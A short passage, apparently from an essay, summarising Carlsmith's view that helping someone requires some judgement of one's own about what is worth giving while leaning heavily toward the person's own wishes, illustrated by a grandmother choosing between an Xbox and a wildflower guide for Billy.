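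Carlsmith therefore accepts, without much enthusiasm, that helping people involves judging for oneself what is worth giving them. He would still lean heavily towards their wishes. If Billy wants an Xbox and his grandmother thinks a guide to wildflowers would be better for him, Carlsmith would usually buy the Xbox. On this view, a generous person should know Billy's ranking and mostly follow it, but still has to decide how far to do so.
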